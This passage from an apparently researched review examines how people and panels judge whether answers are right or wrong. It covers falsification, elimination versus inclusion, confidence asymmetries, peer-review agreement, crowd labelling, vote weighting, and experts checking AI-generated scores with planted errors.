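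By these averages, leaving aside lines that a player called neutral, the masters recognised roughly 67% of their bad lines and the novices 32%. The samples are tiny, and the reported difference in falsifying lines is significant only if the test counts just differences in the predicted direction. The masters also made more correct judgments about lines that were good or level, 3.4 against 1.2, which is an even larger ratio. Cowley and Byrne see a link between expertise and falsification in particular, but knowledge of chess seems to have made the masters better at both kinds of judgment.

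According to BioEd Online, Byrne suspects that the ability to falsify depends on the large store of knowledge that experts build up. The chess results fit this. To reject a plan, a player has to find the opponent's reply that ruins it, and a weaker player who searches just as hard may miss it. The same player would probably recognise the reply at once if the opponent played it. Trying to refute an answer may therefore do little to help a judge without expertise, but such a judge can still use a refutation that someone else supplies.

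### Considering the opposite

A milder instruction asks people to think of reasons why they might be wrong. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, start from Francis Bacon's observation that people neglect possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. One of their two experiments looked at how people evaluate new evidence on social issues, where they tend to find fault with studies that contradict their views. The other looked at how people choose questions to test an impression of someone's personality. Getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias in both experiments, and worked better than telling them to be fair and unbiased. An instruction to be fair doesn't tell people what to do differently, and most of them presumably think they are already being fair.

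In 1980, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had found something similar for confidence. When people answered general-knowledge questions and then wrote down a reason against the answer they had chosen, their confidence matched their accuracy better. Writing down a reason in favour did not help, probably because they had already thought of one.

Listing arguments against an answer can also help experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the tendency for a suggested number to pull people's estimates towards it. Experts in a real-world setting were less affected by the number when they had listed arguments against it. The explanation is that a suggested number brings to mind facts that agree with it, and listing objections brings to mind some that don't.

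None of these results shows that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone might be 90% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time. If listing objections makes them 70% sure of every answer, their confidence matches their accuracy, but they still can't tell which 30% are wrong. If they also have to accept or reject each answer, the extra doubt will lead them to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Their d' rises only if objections come to mind more easily, or seem stronger, when the answer is wrong.

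Looking for evidence against an answer often helps people who know enough about the subject. A cardiologist asked for reasons against a mistaken diagnosis of heart disease can point to a test result that doesn't fit it, but will struggle to find an equally strong reason to reject a correct one. Someone without medical training can say only that doctors sometimes make mistakes, which counts equally against every diagnosis.

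## Does asking people to exclude rather than include change their judgment?

Asking people to think of objections changes what they look for before they give a verdict. Experimenters have also changed the form of the verdict, by asking some people to mark the options worth keeping and others to cross out the rest. Laran and Wilcox, citing 1987 work by Huber and colleagues, report that people keep more applicants when they decide whom to reject than when they decide whom to choose. Logically, the two tasks should give the same result, since an employer who thinks that three of ten applicants deserve an interview can either circle those three or cross out the other seven.

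### Larger sets, more right answers

Yaniv and Schul (1997), in *Elimination and inclusion procedures in judgment*, found the same discrepancy with questions that had several possible answers. In two studies, people either included the likely answers or eliminated the least likely ones. Those who eliminated were left with significantly more answers, and the right one was among them more often.

Larger sets are more likely to contain the right answer anyway, as they were in the exams, so that result may not be a point in favour of rejection. Suppose a judge accurately estimates that five options, A to E, have chances of 50%, 25%, 15%, 7% and 3% of being right. When including, the judge marks only options with at least a 30% chance. When eliminating, the judge crosses out only options with less than a 10% chance.

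| | Including | Eliminating |
|---|---|---|
| Options kept | A | A, B and C |
| Chance that the right answer is among them | 50% | 90% |
| Share of kept options that are right | 50% | 30% |
| Share of dropped options that are wrong | 87.5% | 95% |

The judge has the same beliefs in both columns. Elimination leaves a set of options that is more likely to contain the right answer but is less precise. It also makes each rejection more trustworthy, because the judge removes only the most obviously wrong options.

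The important comparison is therefore between sets of equal size. In three experiments, Heller, Levin and Goransson (2002), in *Selection of strategies for narrowing choice options*, found that exclusion always led to larger sets, but that decision quality did not depend on the strategy once they corrected for set size. This is fairly strong evidence against a special skill at excluding, but it isn't conclusive, because participants chose their own strategy and those who chose exclusion may have differed from the others.

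When a question had a single correct answer, such as which of several fractions is the largest, about 70% of participants chose to exclude options rather than include them. They were less likely to exclude on matters of opinion, such as which city has most influenced American culture, and more likely to do so the harder they found a question. People evidently use elimination when they are unsure of a fact, even though it doesn't seem to give them better answers for the same number of options.

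### The pull of the starting state

Yaniv and Schul (2000), in *Acceptance and Elimination Procedures in Choice*, argue that the same person uses different cut-offs for including and eliminating because each task implies a different status quo. Every option starts outside the set when people include and inside it when they eliminate, and they need a reason to move it. An option that is neither clearly good nor clearly bad gives them no strong reason to do so, so it stays where it started.

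If a share *a* of people include an option and a share *e* of similar people eliminate it, the two should add up to 1. Yaniv and Schul found that they add up to less. The shortfall, 1 − *a* − *e*, measures how far the option's fate depends on the task, and the shortfalls of all the options together equal the difference in average set size:

Σ(1 − *e*) − Σ*a* = Σ(1 − *a* − *e*)

For example, a strong option that 90% include and 5% eliminate adds only 0.05 to the difference, while a middling option that 40% include and 30% eliminate adds 0.30. Yaniv and Schul tested this with realistic career decisions, using options whose strength they had established beforehand. As predicted, middling options produced the largest discrepancy.

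Levin, Jasper and Forbes (1998), in *Choosing versus rejecting options at different stages of decision making*, had people narrow down 24 cars or 32 graduate schools in three stages. People who excluded options kept more of them in the first two stages than people who included options. In the third stage, when everyone had to settle on one, the two groups' choices did not differ systematically. This fits the account well, since a middling option can stay in only as long as people are free to put off deciding about it.

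The discrepancy can also be small. In *Liberal-conservative differences in inclusion-exclusion strategy choice* (Jasper and Ansted, 2008), students who used exclusion kept an average of 8.40 of 16 potential organ recipients, and those who used inclusion kept 8.15. These students, too, had picked their own method.

The most relevant evidence on people judging outside their field comes from a study of the 1999 Israeli parliamentary election. Yaniv, Schul and colleagues (2002), in *Inclusive and exclusive modes of thinking*, asked some respondents which parties would win seats and others which parties would fail to win any. Exclusion again left more parties as possible winners of seats, and the gap was larger among respondents who knew less about politics. People who don't follow elections closely are unsure about most parties, while those who do are unsure about only a few small ones.

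A respondent who has never heard of any of the parties, and who marks a party only with good reason, will mark nothing whether the form asks which parties will win a seat or which will not. A researcher who treats every unmarked party as a verdict will conclude from the first form that the respondent expects no party to win a seat, and from the second that the respondent expects all of them to. The form affects the result more when respondents know less. For the same reason, an answer that a rater leaves unmarked should not be counted as firmly accepted when the task is to flag wrong answers, or as rejected when the task is to tick right ones.

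Yaniv and colleagues connect their findings to an old puzzle in opinion surveys, where people are more willing to say that the government should "not allow" something than that it should "forbid" it. Forbidding sounds like an action that needs a reason, while not allowing sounds like leaving things alone.

### Do people look for faults when they reject?

The starting state affects how much evidence people require, and Eldar Shafir proposed that the task also affects which evidence they weigh. In *Choosing versus rejecting* (Shafir, 1993), he gave people pairs of options in which one was unremarkable and the other had more merits and more faults. In one problem, two parents wanted sole custody of a child. Among people asked which parent should get custody, 64% chose the parent with more merits and faults. Among those asked which parent should be denied custody, 55% rejected that same parent.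 Shafir explained this by proposing that people give more weight to merits when choosing and to faults when rejecting.

If that were right, asking for rejections would be an easy way to make raters attend to errors. But the finding has not held up well. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people online. Two problems gave similar results, two gave opposite ones and four showed no effect. The average effect was −0.01 standard deviations, compared with 0.32 in the original. Four of the problems show how much the results varied:

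| Share preferring the mixed option | 1993, choosing | 1993, rejecting | 2021, choosing | 2021, rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 64% | 45% | 54% | 53% |
| Ice cream flavour | 72% | 55% | 56% | 53% |
| Lottery | 77% | 60% | 85% | 67% |
| Political candidate | 21% | 8% | 9% | 29% |

(People who rejected the unremarkable option count as preferring the mixed one.)

A larger project, Many Labs 2, had already failed to reproduce the custody result. *Choosing rejecting and closely replicating 30 years later* objects that an exact replication can mislead when the meaning of the materials has changed since the original study. That is plausible for the custody problem, since attitudes to working parents have changed, but less so for the lottery problems. Two of the three lottery problems replicated, but the third reversed.

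Chandrashekar and colleagues think Douglas Wedell's proposal explains the pattern better. Wedell proposed that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so they give more weight to any difference between the options when they choose. In the 2021 columns, the popular lottery wins by a larger margin among choosers than among rejecters, and the unpopular candidate also loses by a larger margin among choosers.

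Another possible explanation is that some people who were asked to reject an option mistakenly named the one they liked. If a quarter of them did this, support for the lottery would fall from 85% to 68%, and support for the candidate would rise from 9% to 30%, which is very close to what happened. However, leaving out inattentive participants didn't change the findings, which counts somewhat against this explanation. On either explanation, people's preferences came through less clearly when they rejected than when they chose. None of these problems had a right answer, so the experiments can't show which task makes people more accurate, but they give little reason to expect that the word "reject" will make people better at spotting faults.

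### Confidence in a "no"

Even if people are no more accurate when they reject answers than when they confirm them, their confidence could be a better guide to whether they are right. If a rater's most confident rejections are nearly always correct, developers could act on those and recheck the rest.

Weber, Woodard and Williamson (2013), in *Decision Strategies and the Confidence–Accuracy Relationship in Face Recognition*, showed people faces and later had them mark either the ones they had seen or the ones they had not. Confidence separated correct from incorrect decisions better when people marked the faces they had seen. But this was true only of people who did that task first, so the advantage is not very robust. In a second experiment, everyone marked the faces they had seen, and changing only how people assessed their confidence also changed how well it tracked accuracy.

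Research on police lineups gives a clearer result for acceptances. According to Wixted and Wells (2017), a witness who identifies the suspect with high confidence is surprisingly accurate if the police run the lineup properly, while low-confidence identifications are error-prone. Seale-Carlisle and colleagues add that quick identifications are more accurate than slow ones. Both findings concern witnesses who pick someone, and they may not apply to those who pick no one. A witness who picks a face can compare it with a memory of the culprit, but one who picks no one has to judge that none of the faces matches, and a poor memory would give the same impression as a lineup without the culprit.

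Vision researchers have studied this difference under tighter control. Mazor, Friston and Fleming (2020), in *Distinct neural contributions to metacognition for detecting, but not discriminating visual stimuli*, had 35 people look at visual noise and say whether it contained a faint striped pattern, called a grating. They were right 75% of the time and said "yes" on 49% of trials, so they had almost no bias toward either answer. But they gave the highest of six confidence ratings to 46% of their "yes" answers and only 26% of their "no" answers. Their confidence was also a better guide to accuracy after a "yes". In a comparison task, the same people said which way a grating was tilted, and their confidence was equally informative for both answers. Compared with that task, confidence in the detection task was less informative after a "no" but not clearly more informative after a "yes".

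The likely reason is that a grating can be obvious in a patch of noise, but its absence can't be. In signal detection terms, impressions vary more when the grating is present than when it is absent, so only a "yes" can rest on an impression far from the cut-off between "yes" and "no".

### Finding a flaw and finding none

The grating experiment suggests why some rejections might deserve special trust. A judge who finds a flaw has detected something, like a person who sees the grating, while a judge who accepts an answer after finding no flaw is like a person who sees only noise. If this analogy holds, a judge's confidence should be more informative when they reject an answer for a specific flaw than when they accept one because they found none.

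In Weber and colleagues' experiment, acceptance had the advantage, but this doesn't contradict the reading. Marking a face as seen before rests on a memory that the person has found, so acceptance was the judgment of presence there. The word "yes" or "no" matters less than whether the judge found something, and both verdicts on an answer can rest on either kind of evidence:

| | Something found | Nothing found |
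|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | The judge multiplies two factors and gets the stated number | The judge rereads a proof and notices no error |
| **Reject** | The judge sees that a budget's parts do not add up to its total | The judge searches a library catalogue and cannot find a cited book |

To draw a conclusion from finding nothing, people need to know how likely they would have been to find something if it were there. Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, gives the example of a shopper who can't smell any durian, a pungent fruit, and wonders whether the shop has none or whether their nose is blocked. The shopper sniffs a mandarin and can smell it. This reveals nothing about the shop's stock, but it shows that the shopper's nose works, so they become more confident that there are no durians.

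The same holds for checking answers. Suppose that half of the answers are wrong and that a judge never imagines a flaw that isn't there. If the judge notices 80% of flaws, 83% of the answers that pass the check are right. If the judge notices only 20%, the figure is 56%. Judges who don't know what share of flaws they notice can't tell how likely an answer is to be right when they find no flaw in it. But when they do find a real flaw, it counts against the answer no matter how many others they would have missed.

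People's beliefs about their own abilities influence such judgments. Mazor describes experiments by Fritz Strack and colleagues, who led some people to believe that common words are easy to remember and others to believe that rare words are. In a memory test, people were more likely to say that a word had not been on the list if it was the kind they thought was easy to remember. By the same logic, a reader who overestimates their ability to spot errors will accept too many answers.

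### What would count against this reading?

Mazor, Moran and Fleming (2021), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, tested whether the asymmetry extends from whole objects to single features, such as the stroke that distinguishes a Q from an O. People were more confident when they reported a Q than an O, and their confidence was slightly more informative. The chance that a correct answer got a higher confidence rating than an incorrect one was 0.72 for Q and 0.68 for O, where 0.5 would mean that confidence was uninformative. But differences in how readily people gave each answer could explain that result. With C and O, where the distinguishing feature is the gap in the C, people were again more confident about the C, but their confidence was less informative (0.70 against 0.75). Mazor, Moran and Fleming concluded that the asymmetry probably arises at a low level of vision. If so, it may not occur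 when people read a proof or a medical answer.

According to Mazor's review, the asymmetry also shrinks or even reverses when the obstacle is a lapse of attention rather than a faint image. People seem to notice when their attention has wandered and can trust a "no" less, but they can't tell what their eyes failed to register. Someone checking an answer can likewise miss an error through inattention or because they can't recognize it. A tired accountant who skims a long table may well know that the check was poor, but a reader who has never studied statistics can pass over a misused test without any sign of having missed something. This interpretation therefore seems most plausible for judges outside their own field.

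The same judges are also the most likely to find flaws that don't exist. In the grating experiment, people reported patterns in pure noise, and a layperson can just as easily mistake an unfamiliar but correct step for an error. If people turn out to be as sure of imagined flaws as of real ones, naming a flaw would make them more confident in rejecting an answer without making the rejection more reliable.

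Researchers could test this interpretation directly by having people judge answers already known to be right or wrong, rate their confidence, and point out what is wrong with any answer they reject. If the interpretation is right, confidence should best distinguish correct from incorrect verdicts when people reject an answer and identify a specific flaw. The interpretation would be wrong if confidence distinguished them just as well for acceptances or unexplained rejections.

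Such a test has to allow for the starting state, because requiring judges to name a flaw before rejecting an answer makes acceptance the default. Suppose that 50 of 100 answers are wrong and that a judge rejects 50 answers, 40 of them correctly. When the same judge has to name a flaw, they reject only 22, 20 of them correctly. The share of rejections that are correct rises from 80% to 91%, but the judge now misses 30 wrong answers instead of 10, and d' falls from about 1.7 to 1.5.

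## Do crowds and panels agree more on what is wrong than on what is right?

Developers rarely rely on one person's verdict. When several people agree that an answer is wrong, the reliability of their rejection depends on how accurate each of them is and on whether they make the same mistakes. The most direct evidence on accuracy comes from crowd workers who labelled small photographs, some by naming what a photograph showed and others by naming something it did not show.

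### Naming what a picture does not show

Two studies asked workers to label photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. The collection already has nearly error-free labels, so researchers can check the workers' answers. In *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) showed workers four of the ten classes, drawn at random, and asked them to choose any one that was wrong for the picture. Three workers judged each picture, each with a fresh draw. Workers mistakenly chose the true class 3.93% of the time. Earlier, in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had asked workers to pick the right class from all ten, and about 18% of those labels were wrong.

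Rejecting a wrong class had a lower error rate than picking the right one (3.93% against 18%), but picking did better relative to chance. With 10 classes, random clicking would reject the true class 10% of the time and fail to pick it 90% of the time. Compared with random clicking, the eliminators made 60.7% fewer errors (1 − 3.93/10) and the pickers 80% fewer (1 − 18/90). With 20 classes, the reductions were 44% and 73%. Examiners use the same correction for chance.

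The low error rate also includes many questions that nobody could get wrong. In 60% of cases, the four classes drawn did not include the true class, so any answer was correct. In the other 40%, workers wrongly named the true class about 9.8% of the time. With 20 classes, the four included the true class in only a fifth of cases, and workers then wrongly named it 14% of the time.

That is surprisingly bad. Under the signal detection model applied earlier to exam questions, someone who picks the correct class out of ten 82% of the time has a d' of about 2.5. That person should mistake the true class for the least plausible of four well under 1% of the time. People who eliminated classes should therefore have done better than people who picked one, even after correction for chance, but they did worse.

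Carelessness seems a more likely cause than poor eyesight. A worker who forgets that the task asks for a wrong label, and names what the picture shows, makes an error whenever the true class is on the list. If one answer in ten came from this slip, it would account for the whole 3.93%. Random clicking would not be enough, because even if it caused all of the pickers' mistakes, it would make up 20% of answers, and that would give eliminators an error rate of only 2%. However, the two projects used different workers, and Wei and colleagues paid bonuses for doing more tasks, so some of the gap may come from who did the work.

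Workers also favoured easy eliminations. They tended to reject "airplane" or "automobile" when the picture showed an animal, and an animal when it showed a vehicle. In a second collection of pictures, they preferred to reject "pizza" and "torch", which are easy to recognise, over "cardigan" and "alp". "Not an airplane" is a correct label for a cat, but it doesn't distinguish the cat from a dog. Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, argue for collecting such labels. They give the example of a tomato, which is easier to label "not an animal" than to classify as a fruit or a vegetable, because the rejection doesn't require choosing between the two.

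### Two committees, one pile of papers

Panels that review research have no answer key, so researchers usually measure how often reviewers agree. *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (Cicchetti, 1991) concluded that grant reviewers agree far more often on which applications don't deserve funding than on which ones have scientific merit. In one set of 150 proposals, a second reviewer agreed with 54% of the first reviewer's high ratings and 76% of the low ones. For journal manuscripts, agreement ranged from 44% to 66% on acceptances and from 70% to 78% on rejections.

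The psychologist Gerald Wasserman objected in a commentary published with Cicchetti's article. He imagined two reviewers who, instead of reading the proposals, each draw balls from a bucket holding 52 white balls for "yes" and 98 black balls for "no". They would agree on 35% of acceptances and 65% of rejections. They would jointly accept 18 proposals and jointly reject 64, while the real reviewers jointly accepted 28 and jointly rejected 74. Reading the proposals therefore added ten agreements of each kind.

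It had to come out equal. Suppose that each of two panels accepts a share *p* of the papers, and that both accept a share *a*. Their agreement on acceptances is *a*/*p*, and their agreement on rejections is (1 − 2*p* + *a*)/(1 − *p*). After correction for chance, both become

(*a* − *p*²) / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

When two panels give yes-or-no verdicts and have the same acceptance rate, their agreement cannot show that they are better at recognising bad work than good work.

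Two large experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, show how misleading the uncorrected figures can be. In 2014 the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) later revisited the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

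| Verdict | Both committees gave it | Only one did | Neither did | Agreement on giving it | Agreement on withholding it | Either one, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, 2014 | 22 | 43 | 101 | 51% | 82% | 0.33 |
| Accept, 2021 | 99 | 203 | 580 | 49% | 85% | 0.34 |
| Accept for a talk or special mention, 2021 | 3 | 48 | 831 | 11% | 97% | 0.08 |
| Flag for ethics review, 2021 | 3 | 39 | 840 | 13% | 98% | 0.11 |

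The committees agreed almost perfectly on which papers did not deserve a talk or special mention, but only because so few papers got one. The ethics flags are the most telling case. A flag means that something may be wrong with the paper, so here the negative verdict was the rare one, and the committees hardly ever agreed on it. (The count of 580 joint rejections in 2021 includes 118 papers that the authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those, the corrected figure is 0.31.)

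Journals that accept more papers show the reverse of Cicchetti's pattern. According to EASE's *Are editorial peer reviewers' recommendations reliable?* (2010), reviewers for the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* all advised against rejection for just under half of 2,264 manuscripts, and all advised rejection for less than 10%. Two reviewers who each recommended rejection at random 31% of the time would produce almost the same figures, 48% and 10%.

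Cicchetti replied with a better argument. The corrected figures must be equal only when there are two possible verdicts, and one medical journal had given its reviewers six. Cicchetti reports that across 866 submissions, corrected agreement was 0.44 for "reject" and between 0.27 and 0.33 for the three kinds of acceptance. The difference may be real, or it may arise because reviewers who agreed to accept a paper could still disagree about which kind of acceptance it deserved, while there was only one option for outright rejection. Cicchetti also mentions a counterexample. Reviewers of American Heart Association grant proposals seemed to agree most about the best proposals and least about the worst.

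The same problem is worse in crowdsourced relevance judgments, which people use to evaluate search engines. Workers say whether a document is relevant to a query, and for most queries almost no documents are. Suppose two workers judge 1,000 documents, each marks 100 as relevant, and they agree on 50 of those. Their agreement is 50% on relevant documents and 94% on non-relevant ones, and both figures come to 0.44 when corrected for chance. Adding 1,000 documents that are obviously off topic, all of which both workers reject, raises agreement on non-relevant documents to 97% and the corrected figure to 0.47, although the workers are no better at judging the hard documents. Correcting for chance keeps the base rate from distorting the comparison between the two verdicts, but easy rejections still inflate the corrected figure.

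### Do reviewers know a poor paper when they see one?

To find out whether the 2014 reviewers had been right, and not just whether they agreed, Cortes and Lawrence looked up each paper's citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewing in 2014 was good for identifying poor papers but poor for identifying good ones.

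The low acceptance rate accounts for part of this difference. The accepted papers were roughly the top quarter by score, so their scores covered a narrower range than the rejected papers' scores, and a narrower range weakens the correlation. If scores and logged citations follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.22 in the bottom three quarters implies a correlation of only about 0.15 in the top quarter. The observed correlation was 0.05, but the remaining gap is slightly less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

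Citations are also a noisy measure of quality, and the noise differs between the two groups. The accepted papers all appeared at the same conference, while the rejected ones ranged from papers at other leading conferences to PDFs on the web. Where a paper appears affects how many people read and cite it, so scores may predict the citations of rejected papers partly because later reviewers liked the same papers. But Cortes and Lawrence could trace only 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers. If the missing ones were mostly weak and little cited, the true correlation among rejected papers is probably higher than 0.22, which would help their case.

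Reviewers did know something about which accepted papers would do well. Among those papers, their stated confidence in their reviews had a correlation of 0.25 with citations, perhaps because clearly written papers are easier to judge and to use. Some rejections also look bad in hindsight. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The evidence that reviewers are better at spotting weak papers than strong ones is suggestive at best, and it concerns a paper's influence, which is only loosely related to whether its claims are correct.

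Two older studies that Cicchetti describes come closer to testing whether rejections mean much. Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published psychology articles under invented names, with less prestigious affiliations. Only three were recognised, and 16 of the 18 referees and editors who judged the others recommended rejection. Smigel and Ross sent eight previously rejected manuscripts to new referees, and both referees rejected seven of them. Cicchetti takes this as a sign that reviewers agree more easily on rejection. But these referees rejected earlier successes nearly as often as earlier failures, which is what we would expect if they rejected most of what they saw. (The journals differed and the samples were tiny, and the invented affiliations may have counted against the published articles.)

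### Weighing each judge's yes and no

If judges differ in skill, counting every vote equally wastes information. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) describes the standard solution when judges are independent and each is right with a known probability *p*. Each vote is weighted by log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. In the paper's example, five experts are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. A simple majority is right 82% of the time. With the ideal weights, the best expert outweighs the other four combined, so the panel is right 90% of the time.

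This method gives a judge's "yes" and "no" the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a model that lets the weights differ by giving each judge a separate error rate for each true answer. When judges can only accept or reject, each has a catch rate *k* and accepts a share *H* of right answers. A rejection multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by *k*/(1 − *H*), and an acceptance multiplies them by (1 − *k*)/*H*.

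If a judge catches 45% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10% of right ones, a rejection multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by 4.5, while an acceptance multiplies them by only 0.61. On the logarithmic scale used for weighting votes, the rejection should count about three times as much, because the judge leans strongly towards accepting. For a judge with the same d' who catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 55% of right ones, an acceptance should count about three times as much as a rejection.

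Dawid and Skene's method can estimate these rates even when nobody knows the right answers. It first treats the majority verdict on each item as correct and calculates each judge's error rates against those verdicts. It then uses the rates to estimate how likely each item is to be wrong, recalculates the rates from these probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. Within a few rounds, the method gives almost no weight to a judge who accepts everything.

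A judge's catch rate can only be estimated from wrong answers. If 49 of 50 answers are right, the estimate depends on a single item, and adding answers already known to be wrong would help. A more serious weakness is the assumption that judges make mistakes independently. If four workers share a misconception and a fifth knows better, the method will probably rate the fifth as unreliable.

### Marking every answer that might be right

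A crowd worker who can't decide between two options can still say which others are wrong, as students do in elimination tests. In *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (2015), Shah, Zhou and Peres proposed collecting this knowledge by having workers mark every option they think might be right. The requester then counts the marks.

Suppose the right answer is D. One worker can rule out A and B, another B and C, and a third A and C. If they mark every option they can't rule out, D gets three marks and the others get one each, so the panel finds the answer although none of its members knew it. If each worker had to pick one option, they would guess between their remaining two, and D would win about 63% of the time, with ties broken at random. Combining rejections helps here because the workers can rule out different options. If all three could rule out only A and B, the panel still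 couldn't tell whether the answer was C or D.

Workers also need a reason not to mark every option. Shah, Zhou and Peres use payments that shrink by a factor of 1 − *ρ* for each extra option marked. Suppose *ρ* is 0.2 and workers get nothing unless they mark the right option. A worker who is 70% sure of C and 30% sure of D expects 70% of the full payment for marking C alone, and 80% for marking both. If they were 90% sure of C, marking C alone would pay better. The worker should reject D only when they are more than 80% sure that it is wrong, the same cut-off as in the traditional scoring of five-option elimination tests. By changing *ρ*, a requester can set how sure workers should be before they reject an option.

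### One veto or a majority?

When a panel judges a single answer, someone has to decide how many judges must vote against it for the panel to reject it. The table shows the results for five independent judges who each catch 45% of wrong answers and wrongly reject 10% of right ones.

| Who has to reject the answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Correct rejections if half the answers are wrong | Correct rejections if a tenth are wrong |
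|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge working alone | 45% | 10% | 82% | 33% |
| At least one of five | 95% | 41% | 70% | 20% |
| At least two of five | 74% | 8% | 90% | 50% |
| At least three of five | 41% | 1% | 98% | 84% |

If any of the five judges can veto an answer, a wrong one is accepted only when all five miss the error, which happens 5% of the time (0.55⁵). But all five must also accept a right answer, which happens only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Majority voting almost never rejects a right answer, though it catches fewer errors than one judge working alone.

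That last result is consistent with the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet proved in the 18th century. The theorem says that if independent judges are each right more than half the time, a large enough majority vote is almost certain to be right. These judges are right 67.5% of the time when half of the answers are wrong, but only 45% of the time on the wrong answers alone. Enlarging the panel therefore makes a majority less likely to catch an error, and a very large panel would catch almost none.

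All three panel rules separate right answers from wrong ones better than a single judge does, raising d' from about 1.2 to between 1.9 and 2.1. They differ mainly in how readily the panel rejects. The best rule depends on the base rate of wrong answers and on which mistakes are worse. If half the answers are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, two rejections should be enough to reject an answer. Two rejections and three acceptances multiply the odds that the answer is wrong by 4.5² × 0.61³, or about 4.6, whereas one rejection and four acceptances multiply them by only 0.63. If a tenth of the answers are wrong, the odds start at one to nine, so an answer with two rejections is still more likely to be right than wrong, and the panel should require a third.

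### Errors that everyone misses

Real judges often miss the same errors. Suppose that half of the wrong answers look exactly like right ones to all five judges, so each judge rejects them only 10% of the time, and that each judge catches 80% of the other half. Each judge still catches 45% of wrong answers overall. If any one judge can veto an answer, the panel now catches 70% of wrong answers instead of 95%. It still rejects 41% of right answers, and it rejects the wrong answers with hidden errors at the same rate because the judges can't tell the two apart. A majority vote catches 48% of wrong answers, slightly more than before, because the errors that judges can see are now easier to catch. Adding more judges with the same training would not help with the hidden errors, but adding one judge who could see them would help a lot, provided the others couldn't outvote that judge.

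Judges can also share reasons for rejecting right answers. If all five have learned the same outdated rule and reject the same 10% of right answers because of it, a majority will wrongly reject 10% of them, instead of the roughly 1% expected if their errors were independent. A unanimous rejection would then be no more reliable than a rejection by one judge.

The photographs labelled by Wei and colleagues show that real workers' mistakes can be far from independent. Three different people labelled each picture, and the published error rates imply that all three chose the same wrong class for about 240 of the 50,000 pictures. If their mistakes had been independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, this would have happened three or four times. Majority voting left 9% of the labels wrong, compared with about 6% under the same assumptions. Some classes, such as trucks and cars, are easy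 to confuse, and a blurry picture of a truck can lead everyone to the same wrong label.

Discussion makes reviewers agree even more. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) cites a study of ICLR, another machine-learning conference, in which disagreement between reviewers fell by 9 to 10% after authors replied to the reviews, and reviewers' final scores depended partly on their colleagues' scores. Some of this may be real learning, since one reviewer can point out an error that the others missed. But anyone who counts the final scores as independent opinions will overestimate how much evidence they provide. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the two committees were each unanimous on 24 papers but reached opposite decisions on them.

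## How well do people catch errors in AI answers they could not have produced?

When every judge on a panel lacks the same piece of knowledge, they will all accept the same wrong answer. This is especially worrying when the answers come from an AI system that outperforms its judges. Most experiments on people checking AI answers report how often the final answer was right, which mixes the errors people caught with the right answers they rejected. *EduPanel* reports separate figures for the two, and the averages in some other experiments limit what those figures could be.

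### Planted errors in AI scores

Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 educational videos and scored each on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing, from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI system's score for each aspect, with its reasons, and rated how far they agreed with it from 1 to 5. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors. An agreement rating of 1 or 2 counted as a rejection.

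The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and rejected 10% of the correct scores. That gives a d' of about 1.1 and a c of about −0.7, so they had some skill but leaned strongly towards accepting. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, which turn the worst possible score into the best or the reverse.

The experts gave 312 ratings of planted errors and 960 of correct scores. At the published rates, they rejected about 137 of the errors and 96 of the correct scores, so 59% of their rejections were correct, compared with 83% of their acceptances. But only a quarter of the scores were wrong. If half had been wrong, 81% of rejections and 62% of acceptances would have been correct at the same rates.

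Both rates are somewhat rough. A rating of 3 counts as accepting, although an expert who chose it may have had no opinion. One researcher decided which scores were correct after reading the AI's comments, and a score could be a point off and still count as correct. Some of the 96 wrongful rejections may therefore have been justified.

In other ways the test was easier than judging answers beyond one's expertise. The experts had already scored every video, so they could compare the AI's score with their own, and the researchers left out planted errors that required outside knowledge to detect. The experts did badly when they needed such knowledge. In one video, the narrator says that DNA is copied during prophase I, an early stage of the cell division that produces sperm and eggs, but the cell actually copies its DNA before division begins. The AI system flagged the mistake, whereas all 12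 experts accepted the explanation when they first scored the video, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

After seeing the AI's scores, the experts revised only 21% of their own scores where the AI's was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. An expert who thinks the AI is wrong has no reason to change their own score, so counting only revisions would have missed most of the rejections.

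### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

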